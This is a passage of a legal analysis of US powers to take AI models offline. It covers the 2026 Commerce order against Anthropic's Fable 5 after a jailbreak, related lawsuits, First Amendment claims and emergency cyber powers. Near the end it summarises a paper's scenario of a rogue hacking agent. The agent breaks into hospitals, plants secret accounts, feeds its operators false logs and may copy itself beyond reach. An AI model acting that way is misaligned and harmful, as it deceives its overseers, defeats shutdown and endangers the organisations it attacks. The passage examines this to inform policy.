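Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to restore its access during the case to prevent the destruction of its business. Section 4821 removes provisions of the APA, including the power to postpone an agency's action, so a company in Legion's position has to ask for a preliminary injunction. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour it.

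Lost revenue does not usually count as irreparable harm, but the D.C. Circuit makes an exception if the loss threatens the survival of the business. This probably explains why Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion added that AI was advancing so fast that a company could never regain the ground it lost to competitors during a suspension. Anthropic still had other models to sell, so it would have struggled to show that its survival was at stake. It could instead have pointed out that a court could not compensate it later, because the APA does not provide for damages. Judges also treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable, which gives a company a reason to include a First Amendment claim.

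The public interest would be the government's strongest ground. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court sided with the Navy over sonar exercises that might harm whales, after senior officers swore that the restrictions would hamper training against submarines. In a case about an AI model, officials could submit similar statements about cyberattacks, and the export regulations provide for the judge to see classified material without the company. A judge who wrongly lifted the order might share the blame for an attack, so a request to restore access for known business customers, with the jailbreak blocked, would have a better chance than one to restore it for everyone.

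The choice of plaintiff also matters because *Trump v. CASA* (2025) limits an injunction to what is necessary to give complete relief to the people who sued. A court could have protected Legion by barring officials from penalising Anthropic for serving Legion's staff. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether to switch the models back on for one customer. If Anthropic had sued and won, complete relief would have covered its whole service, and all its customers would have benefited.

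Customers can get wider relief by suing together as a class. Legion also asked the court to vacate the letter for everyone, but courts usually rely on the APA for that power, so section 4821 probably prevented the court from doing so.

### When lifting an order ends the case

Legion dropped its lawsuit after it regained access, before a judge ruled on any of its claims. If it had continued, the government would have argued that the case was moot.

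*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) would have been Legion's best answer. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, sued because the government had put him on its No Fly List. He alleged that FBI agents had offered to take him off if he became an informant. The government removed him in 2016 and later declared that it would not put him back "based on the currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not make his case moot. A defendant that stops what it was doing must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to start again, and the government's statement did not rule out listing Fikre again for the same conduct.

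Lutnick gave Anthropic an even weaker assurance, because he expressly kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement. Under *Fikre*, a case by Anthropic would have had a good chance of surviving. The government could respond that the new classifier had fixed the original problem, and that any later order would therefore rest on new facts and raise a new dispute.

It could also cite the D.C. Circuit's *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State, et al* (2007). The State Department had a policy of refusing an arms manufacturer's export licence applications. While the company's appeal was pending, the department wrote that it would end the policy in 14 days and consider each application on its merits. The court dismissed the appeal as moot because the company had "pointed to nothing" to suggest that the refusals would resume. It also vacated the lower court's decision, with both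 sides' support, and left open whether the APA applied to such refusals.

*US Ordnance* is weaker authority than *Fikre*. The judges did not publish it as a full opinion. They also expected the company to produce evidence that the department might repeat its conduct, whereas *Fikre* puts the burden on the government. The company had also agreed that the department's letter solved its immediate problem. Lutnick's warning is the kind of evidence of possible repetition that the company lacked.

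Courts will also hear a dispute that has ended if the same party is likely to face it again and such disputes always end too quickly for a court to decide them. An 18-day order is too short for full litigation. Anthropic could point to Lutnick's warning to show that it might receive another. A customer would have more difficulty because it would have to show that a future order was likely to affect a model it used.

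### Why a company might negotiate anyway

Anthropic chose to negotiate even though it had a good argument about the meaning of "export" and reasonable constitutional claims. The most obvious reason is that litigation is slow. In the tariff litigation, two trial courts ruled against the government within about six weeks of the first lawsuits, but the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals, and the Supreme Court's decision took another nine months. Importers could at least seek refunds of what they had paid. A developer whose model stayed offline that long would permanently lose customers, and newer models might have replaced its model by then.

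A company also can't safely ignore an order while it waits for a ruling, since Lutnick had threatened criminal penalties. It needs the government's cooperation on other matters too, as officials help test Anthropic's models before release and decide which foreign partners may use the most powerful ones. When reporters asked about Legion's lawsuit, Anthropic did not endorse the claims but referred them to an earlier statement in which it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership", The Next Web reported.

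Anthropic already knew from its dispute with the Pentagon how uncertain a lawsuit could be. It won in the trial court in California, but a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic then asked the court to reconsider, as Law360 reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The D.C. Circuit would also have heard any appeal in Legion's case.

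A negotiated return produces no ruling, so the next developer to receive such a letter knows no more about its rights than Anthropic did. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic also made commitments about future models to get these two models back. It would have difficulty challenging them in court, because the government can say that Anthropic agreed to them.

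## What if the government acts by informal pressure or to punish a critic?

Anthropic received a letter that a court could have examined, but a company that withdraws its model because officials asked it to may have no order to challenge. The First Amendment still applies, because a request backed by a threat can amount to coercion. It also forbids officials from using an otherwise lawful power to punish someone for speaking. In 2026, Anthropic accused the Pentagon of such retaliation, and two federal courts disagreed about the claim.

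### When a request becomes coercion

In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. It couldn't ban books or fine anyone, but it sent lists of titles it found objectionable to Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler that supplied Bantam's paperbacks to most of the state. The commission thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done. The firm stopped selling the books and sent back its unsold copies.

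Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them, eight to one, in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). The state argued that the commission only gave advice. Justice Brennan replied that people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and he treated the scheme as a prior restraint without any safeguards. His opinion still allows officials to talk informally to a business in a genuine effort to help it obey a valid law.

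In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018 that she would be less interested in pursuing their other breaches of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Justice Sotomayor wrote that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not coerce its business partners to suppress its views. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges look at the official's wording and tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences.

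Proving that the pressure worked can be harder. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, claiming that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. Justice Barrett, writing for a majority of six, held that they had no standing to sue. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had started before much of the pressure, so the users could not show that officials had caused particular removals or were likely to cause more. Justice Alito dissented because he thought at least one user had shown this.

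*Murthy* is a bigger obstacle for a model's customers than for its developer. The developer can testify about why it withdrew the model, but a customer would have to prove that the developer gave in to officials rather than deciding on its own that the model was unsafe.

### Two requests in June 2026

On 12 June, before sending the letter, officials wanted Fable 5 taken offline. The two sides disagree about whether officials pleaded with Anthropic or gave it 90 minutes to comply. Under *Vullo*, that difference in tone matters, as does the Commerce Department's power over Anthropic, which it used the same day. It is less clear whether anyone mentioned a penalty during the calls, but a deadline usually implies one.

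Anthropic's failure to comply would be a weak defence for the government against a claim of coercion, because Sotomayor wrote that officials may not even "attempt to coerce" people in order to suppress disfavoured views. The government's better defence is that her rule requires an aim of suppressing such views. Officials were asking Anthropic to deal with a jailbreak, and nothing in the public accounts of the calls suggests that they objected to an opinion. Once the letter arrived, Anthropic had a formal order to challenge and little reason to sue over the phone calls.

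OpenAI's case is different because OpenAI agreed. On 26 June, at the government's request, it gave its new model GPT-5.6 only a limited launch. Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks by then, and Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5 the same day. An OpenAI executive would have known what might follow a refusal, even if no official mentioned export controls. By the logic of *Bantam Books*, a polite request can be coercive in those circumstances.

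But OpenAI may also have thought a gradual launch was sensible. The June executive order had invited developers to cooperate in roughly this way. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 sooner would have trouble establishing standing under *Murthy*. OpenAI would have standing, but it would have to accuse the government of coercion after publicly cooperating with it. It would also need to show that officials were trying to suppress speech, and a request to delay a model because of its hacking ability probably wouldn't show that.

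### The contract dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, was much more open about its reasons for acting against Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her August 2026 opinion for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

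That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, or he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day, in a post calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation on X and added that no military contractor "may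 conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

None of these measures was a withdrawal order, but Hegseth's post pressured Anthropic's private customers, much as Vullo had allegedly pressured the NRA's insurers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

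Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Lin suspended all three measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, called her decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

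### How a court decides whether the government retaliated

A company that claims retaliation has to show three things:

1. The First Amendment protected what it said or did.
2. The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing.
3. The protected speech was a substantial motive for the response.

The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Suppose a restaurant owner criticises the mayor, and inspectors then close his kitchen because of rats. If they would have closed any kitchen with that many rats, he loses, even if the mayor was glad to see it closed. But the city has to show that it would have closed the kitchen, not just that it could have.

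On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. She found direct evidence of the government's motive in its own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael had written in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

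The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. Lin didn't believe this. Anthropic had imposed the same two restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised its work, and nobody had recorded a supply-chain concern until the argument became public. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to square with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. The government's lawyers also said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that the government would have designated Anthropic even if the company had accepted the term.

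Some lawyers were not persuaded that speech was the issue. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had questioned Anthropic's speech claim in March. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued for the America First Policy Institute that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but it does not explain why Hegseth told contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

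Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's public argument about its restrictions. As Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected speech. A developer that refused to withdraw a model but said nothing in public would therefore get less help from her opinion.

### What else the Pentagon did wrong

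Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Damage to reputation does not normally support such a claim, but it can when the government also takes away a legal right. Anthropic had lost the right to compete for federal work. The government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply first, because its main fear rested on a mistake that the company could easily have corrected. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

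The designation also failed on statutory grounds. The procurement law Hegseth used deals with the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. Hegseth also had to determine that milder measures were not reasonably available, and he asserted this without discussing any. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic.

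Finally, she found the designation arbitrary and apparently pretextual. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael also soon dropped the memo's central claim. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude mid-operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates.

In one of her smaller rulings, Lin held that Hegseth's post about contractors was a final agency action that a court could review. She rejected the government's argument that the post had no legal effect because he plainly had no power to order a boycott. She reasoned that Hegseth headed the department, he had used the words "effective immediately", and the Pentagon could enforce the boycott by declining to hire anyone who ignored it. By the same reasoning, a Cabinet secretary who announced online that a model must come down at once could not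 avoid a lawsuit by calling the announcement just a post. A private phone call asking for a pause is much further from a final decision.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against several agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. She cancelled the designation and permanently barred the participating agencies from carrying out the measures, but left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier and to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

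### A different answer in Washington

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring a separate case there. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime.

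On 25 September the same panel ruled against Anthropic, two to one. Judge Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its views on regulation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). He also accepted that, because speed was necessary, the Pentagon could hear Anthropic's side after the exclusion. It had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June.

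Lin's case involved a narrower statute than the 2018 Act, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with her reading of it. The 2018 Act also covers a supplier that may "manipulate" a product, and he held that manipulation requires no bad motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" implied deception. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

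The disagreement about motive is harder to explain by the difference in statutes, because both courts considered the same dispute. One reason may be that Lin also had to judge the President's ban and Hegseth's boycott, which look much more like punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own suppliers does.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the Ninth Circuit had put the government's appeal against the March injunction on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 Act, but the government-wide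 ban and the boycott remain blocked.

### Could Anthropic have made this claim against the June letter?

A retaliation claim would have been attractive to Anthropic because Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, but not from the Constitution. Lin also noted that courts in her circuit often let a company look beyond the agency's official file when it brings a constitutional claim, so Anthropic might have obtained the emails and call notes behind the letter.

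The circumstances were suspicious. When Lutnick wrote on 12 June, Anthropic was suing the administration in two courts. The First Amendment protects such lawsuits as well as criticism of the government. Hegseth had refused nine days earlier to reconsider the second exclusion. Lutnick named a single company, gave no facts, and included Mythos 5, which the jailbreak barely affected. In February, Trump had threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against Anthropic if it did not help while agencies phased out its products.

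The government's evidence on motive is stronger than it was in the Pentagon case, though. Amazon's report reached officials on 11 June and gave them a new and specific reason to act the next day. More than three months had passed since the public quarrel. Since then, the White House had held friendly talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and the government had reportedly let the June release go ahead. Officials who wanted to punish the company could have objected to that release. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Lutnick lifted the requirement after 18 days, whereas Trump and Hegseth had meant their measures to be permanent.

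Lin distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit case that would help the government here. Federal workers' unions had challenged an executive order as retaliation and cited hostile remarks in the accompanying talking points. They lost because the order itself contained no such language, had a legitimate basis in national security, and would have been issued anyway. The June letter looks more like that order than like Hegseth's post, since Lutnick gave a security reason and the published passages do not attack Anthropic's opinions.

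OpenAI's limited launch also helps the government, because it suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general. Anthropic could answer that it received an order with criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request. The government could reply that OpenAI agreed and Anthropic did not. Under Katsas's reasoning, punishing a company for refusing a demand is not the same as punishing its speech. That reasoning would bind a trial court in Washington, where Anthropic's customer Legion sued, but not one in San Francisco.

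On the public evidence, the claim would probably fail, because the government can plausibly argue that it would have acted on Amazon's report whoever had made the model. Internal messages could change that, especially if they showed that officials had planned to restrict Anthropic before they heard about the jailbreak, and had discussed its lawsuits or politics while planning it. The NSA's reported push for controls before Fable's release would not be enough, because the apparent reason was Chinese access to Mythos, which would support the government's defence.

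## Can emergency cybersecurity powers be used against a model?

In June 2026 officials used export law to deal with what they described as a hacking problem. Congress has passed several emergency laws that cover cyber threats, but those laws would not have let officials take Claude Fable 5 offline. Each applies to the government's own computers, to technology with foreign ties, or to a single industry such as the railways. None clearly lets an official order an American company to withdraw its model from the public.

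### Emergency directives to federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues the best-known emergency orders. Section 3553 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency directive when a known or reasonably suspected threat, flaw or incident substantially threatens an agency's information security.

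A directive can require "any lawful action", but it goes to the heads of federal agencies and covers only systems that handle agency information, including those a contractor runs for an agency. It does not cover national security systems or the most sensitive Pentagon and intelligence systems. CISA could therefore order the Labor Department to stop using a model that endangered the department's records, but it could not order the developer to stop serving the model to a bank.

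Within those limits, CISA can act quickly. On 25 February 2026 it gave agencies until the end of 26 February to list their affected Cisco networking systems and until 5 pm on 27 February to install fixes, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Calls on Agencies to Secure Cisco SD-WAN Systems* (2026). In October it gave them two days to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026).

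These orders affect private companies indirectly. On the evening of the Cisco directive, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, emailed every provider in its marketplace. The message, FedRAMP's *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026), warned that "this is a real emergency and action is required". A provider that ignored it might have lost government business but could have kept serving its other customers.

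Section 3553 also has safeguards that the June letter lacked. The Secretary must give reasons for an emergency directive, state how long it will last, choose the least intrusive means possible and keep it as short as practicable. The section also requires procedures for notifying third parties whom a directive might affect. In practice, though, directives can stay in force for years. HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives* (2026) describes ten directives that CISA issued between 2019 and 2024 and retired all at once. An old order to install a software update does little harm, but an order that kept a model offline for six years would destroy the product.

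If a directive would be too slow to stop an imminent attack, the Secretary can authorise use of the government's own intrusion-prevention tools and must tell Congress within seven days. This power, too, protects only agency systems. CISA has no comparable authority over AI developers. In October 2026, it and the NSA published security advice for developers, including how to stop models escaping from test environments. The advice was voluntary (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

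### How the government removed Kaspersky from its computers

Kaspersky Lab is a Russian company whose antivirus software once ran on many federal computers. In September 2017 the Acting Secretary of Homeland Security told most federal agencies to begin removing the software within 90 days. She used a binding operational directive, which is similar to the emergency directive that section 3553 also authorises.

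Antivirus software needs deep access to the computer it protects, and Russian law could require Kaspersky to help the country's intelligence services. U.S. officials feared that Russia could use the software to get into federal systems, with or without the company's consent. In a later complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) noted that Homeland Security officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever facilitated a breach.

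Kaspersky had about two months to respond before the Acting Secretary's successor made a final decision in December. It sued, arguing among other things that it should have had a chance to respond before the directive came out, as SecurityWeek reported. Congress meanwhile passed a ban that covered more Kaspersky products and more agencies. Kaspersky filed a second lawsuit claiming that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws because the British Parliament had used them to sentence people to death.

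In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), the D.C. Circuit rejected Kaspersky's bill of attainder claim. The statute named the company, so the dispute was about whether the ban was a punishment. Judge Tatel gave most weight to whether the burden was so disproportionate to the stated purpose that the purpose looked like a pretext. He found that it was not, because experts had warned Congress of a serious risk and Congress did not have to wait for the damage to happen.

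Kaspersky suggested milder measures, such as a ban with an expiry date. It also proposed debarment, the ordinary way to bar a company from government contracts, which would have given it more procedural protection. Tatel replied that debarment would have stopped new contracts but left the software on government computers. He also distinguished Kaspersky from the people whom earlier bills of attainder had driven out of their professions for their politics, because he saw the government as a customer that had decided to buy elsewhere.

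An AI developer could use part of this reasoning. Tatel stressed that everyone except the government could still buy Kaspersky's products, which would not be true if Congress withdrew a named model from the whole public. However, the same court rejected a similar claim by TikTok in 2024, even though that law did affect the public. The ban on bills of attainder also restricts legislatures, so it would have been little use against a letter from a Cabinet secretary.

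The court never decided whether Kaspersky should have been heard before the 2017 directive, because the company had no standing to challenge it. Striking down the directive would not have helped Kaspersky while the broader statute remained in force. In 2019 Congress added a clause to section 3553 providing that nothing in the section requires the Secretary to notify a private company before issuing a binding operational directive. A company could still argue that the Fifth Amendment requires notice.

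### Excluding a supplier from government work

Three weeks after the Kaspersky ruling, the President signed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets officials impose similar bans without a new statute each time. The Secretary of Homeland Security can order civilian agencies to exclude a supplier or remove its products, and the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can do the same for their own agencies. An agency head can also exclude a supplier from that agency's sensitive purchases.

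Before excluding a supplier, officials must find a supply-chain risk, such as the possibility that someone will sabotage or manipulate a product. The supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to reply, but an agency head can act first if national security makes the matter urgent. An exclusion has no fixed end, though officials must review it every year. The supplier can challenge it in the D.C. Circuit, as Anthropic did after the Pentagon excluded it in 2026.

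Contractors may also have to remove the supplier's products from their government work, but an exclusion is still a purchasing ban, not a withdrawal order.

### The nationwide ban on Kaspersky

The Commerce Department has much broader power over technology from foreign adversaries. Executive Order 13873 and the rules under it, now in part 791 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, let the Commerce Secretary prohibit transactions in communications technology that pose an undue or unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety. The supplier must also be owned or controlled by a foreign adversary, such as Russia or China, or be subject to that country's laws or orders.

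Commerce first used this power to ban a product in June 2024, according to International Trade Insights (2024), and the product was Kaspersky's software. The process, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), took nearly three years:

- In August 2021 the Justice Department asked Commerce to review Kaspersky's American business.
- Commerce demanded documents in May 2022 and met the company twice that year.
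- After consulting other agencies, it sent Kaspersky a proposed ban with its reasons in October 2023.
- Kaspersky presented its case in person in December and replied in writing in January 2024, suggesting ways to reduce the risk.
- The Secretary signed the final ban on 14 June.

Commerce answered Kaspersky's arguments in a confidential appendix and summarised its conclusions in public. Kaspersky had offered, for example, to change its American operations and staffing, but its engineers in Russia would still have had access to customers' systems. The company did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from Russia's security service.

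Under the ban, Kaspersky could not sign new American customers after 20 July, but it could send updates to existing ones until 29 September. Anyone who violated the ban faced civil penalties, or criminal penalties if they did so wilfully. The company began to close its American business in July.

Commerce gave Kaspersky a far more careful procedure than it gave Anthropic two years later. Anthropic's case was more urgent, since officials thought an attack using Fable might be only days away, while Americans had been using Kaspersky's software for years. Even so, Commerce could have given Anthropic a shorter version of some of the same steps, such as a written explanation and a chance to propose a fix. A company in Kaspersky's position may also get fuller review in court, because Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act but did not exempt this power.

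Commerce could not have used the power against Fable, because Anthropic is an American company and no foreign adversary controls it. Commerce could much more easily use it against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and the original 2021 rules already listed technology integral to artificial intelligence. An American company might also be affected if it built its product on a Chinese model's weights, since the Kaspersky ban extended to other companies' products that contained Kaspersky's software.

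Banning a model's weights would have less effect than banning antivirus software, because a downloaded model keeps working without updates. When Commerce banned Kaspersky in 2024, it did not need to make Americans delete the copies they already had, and it didn't, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates about new threats. A Chinese developer could also argue that its model's answers are "informational materials", which the sanctions law behind these rules protects. Commerce avoided some of that argument in the Kaspersky ban by exempting services that were "purely informational or educational".

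### Emergency rules for railways and airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has one of the broadest emergency powers over private companies. Under section 114(l)(2) of Title 49, its Administrator can issue a security directive without notice or comment after deciding that immediate action is necessary to protect transport security. The directive expires after 90 days unless a board of officials from several departments ratifies it, in which case it can last up to a year. A company can challenge it directly in a federal appeals court.

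TSA began using the power for pipeline cybersecurity after criminals disrupted the Colonial Pipeline in 2021. It issued a directive for major railways in October 2022 and has renewed it every year since. Railways must separate parts of their networks, monitor them for attacks and install security updates. TSA estimated that a similar permanent rule would cost freight railways about $100 million a year.

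Two railways that trade as CN argued that a threat lasting for years could not be an emergency. Railway associations supported them, complaining that TSA was using emergency authority to avoid a normal rulemaking in which the associations could take part (Railway Age, *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*). The Seventh Circuit ruled for TSA in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration* (Kirsch, 2025).

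Kirsch admitted that CN's argument had "intuitive appeal", but said the statute requires only that the Administrator has determined that a directive must be issued immediately. He pointed out that the United States has been under a declared emergency concerning Iran since 1979. TSA had also updated its directives as new intelligence arrived, limited them to the most important railways and begun work on a permanent rule. Kirsch relied only on the public reasons in the directives, although the government had also given the court classified material.

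The ratification requirement has been a weak check. Kirsch found no public record that the board had approved the 2025 directive, but assumed that it had, because official notices often came late. In January 2025, for example, a notice in the Federal Register (2025) announced approvals from November 2023 and July 2024. A company might have to obey a directive for months without being able to find out whether it was still valid.

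An airport in Spokane, Washington, lost a similar case in January 2026. TSA had proposed cybersecurity rules for airports in 2022, received hundreds of comments and withdrawn the proposal. Four months later it put much the same rules into force through a separate emergency procedure. In *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held that TSA's general responsibility for aviation security includes protecting against cyberattacks. The airport also argued that the Transportation Security Oversight Board had never ratified the rules, but the court refused to consider this argument because nobody had raised it with TSA first. A company that receives an emergency cybersecurity order should therefore send the agency every specific objection it has, even if it expects the agency to ignore them.

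TSA can lose in court when it doesn't claim an emergency. In *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration* (2025), decided a day after CN's case, the D.C. Circuit ruled against TSA's requirement that airports physically screen their workers. TSA had asked only airports for comments, when it should have asked the public, including the workers. But the judges delayed the effect of their ruling until TSA could adopt a proper rule, because they were worried about security in the meantime. A developer could win a case against a withdrawal order on similar grounds and still be unable to redeploy its model.

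TSA could probably order a railway to stop using a particular AI model in its signalling or other critical systems. Ordering the developer to withdraw the model from everyone would be much harder. If attackers were using the model against railways, the government could argue that it threatens transport security. It could also point out that Kirsch found TSA's authority over rail cybersecurity in a "mosaic" of general provisions, without requiring any of them to mention cybersecurity by name. But CN and Spokane both ran transport services, and a model developer does not. A court would probably want clearer words from Congress before it let TSA withdraw a model because someone might use it to attack a railway.

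### Cutting off the electricity

Officials who cannot order a developer to switch off its model might instead try to cut the power to the data centre where it runs. The Energy Department has two main emergency powers over the grid, but Congress designed both to keep electricity available.

Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Department of Energy can order power companies to generate or deliver electricity during an emergency such as a shortage. In May 2025 it used this power to stop a utility from closing a power station of about 1,500 megawatts in Michigan, as Klass and Owen (2026) describe in *The President and the Power Grid*. Orders that conflict with environmental rules last up to 90 days, but the department can renew them. A utility can ask the department to reconsider an order and then challenge it in a federal appeals court. An order to stop supplying one customer would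 do nearly the opposite of the Michigan order. Klass and Owen see the recent orders as part of a shift in control of the grid from expert agencies to the President, and connect it to the Supreme Court's recent decisions on emergency powers.

Congress added the second power in 2015. If the President declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can order measures to protect or restore the grid's reliability without giving notice or holding a hearing. An order can last up to 15 days at a time and can bind those who own, operate or use critical parts of the grid. It might cover a data centre if a model running there was attacking power stations. The power would be hard to use against a model that was attacking banks, because the measures have to be for the grid's reliability.

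Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut power to an AI system. They imagine a firm that builds a hacking agent from a licensed model and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, including hospitals, and creates secret accounts. It also gives the firm false activity logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The model's original developer has no control over the altered version.

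In this scenario, officials would first have to find the computers running the model. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so it could be in many more places. Cutting the grid connection might then achieve nothing, because in two recent events, data centres that lost grid power kept running on backup power. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to shut the system down would be through the courts, with a power cut as a weak last resort. Even that would fail if the agent could copy itself elsewhere faster than officials could find it.

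The paper is about AI systems that escape human control, but in June Anthropic controlled its models and obeyed the letter within hours. Cutting the power would also have been a crude way to deal with a defiant developer, since it could disrupt other companies that use the same data centre and leave the model running in others.

### What officials could have done in June

On 12 June officials could have ordered civilian agencies to stop using Fable if they thought it endangered the agencies' systems. They could also have started to exclude Anthropic from government purchases, and perhaps told railways, pipelines and airports not to use the model in critical systems. Everyone else, including any attackers, would have kept access.

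Emergency cybersecurity powers suit a product like Kaspersky's, which was a threat because it was installed on the computers that needed protection, so removing the software removed the threat. But a hacker can use a jailbroken model against a railway that has never used it. Officials then have to stop the hacker's access, which only the provider can do, and these powers don't let them order the provider to do it. This helps explain why officials turned to export law, even though it is doubtful that export law covers API access. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give them that power over providers.

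For now, the government has a clearer legal route to banning a Chinese company's model across the United States than to withdrawing an American one. But the Kaspersky ban took years, so that route may not be much help in an emergency either.

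## How do the European Union and other governments order a withdrawal?

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a statute that lets officials have an AI model taken off the market, whoever made it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had this power since 2 August 2026. By early December, it had publicly gone no further than asking developers for information. Most of the practical experience therefore comes from privacy regulators, which have used much older laws to take two chatbots out of use.

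### The Commission's power over models

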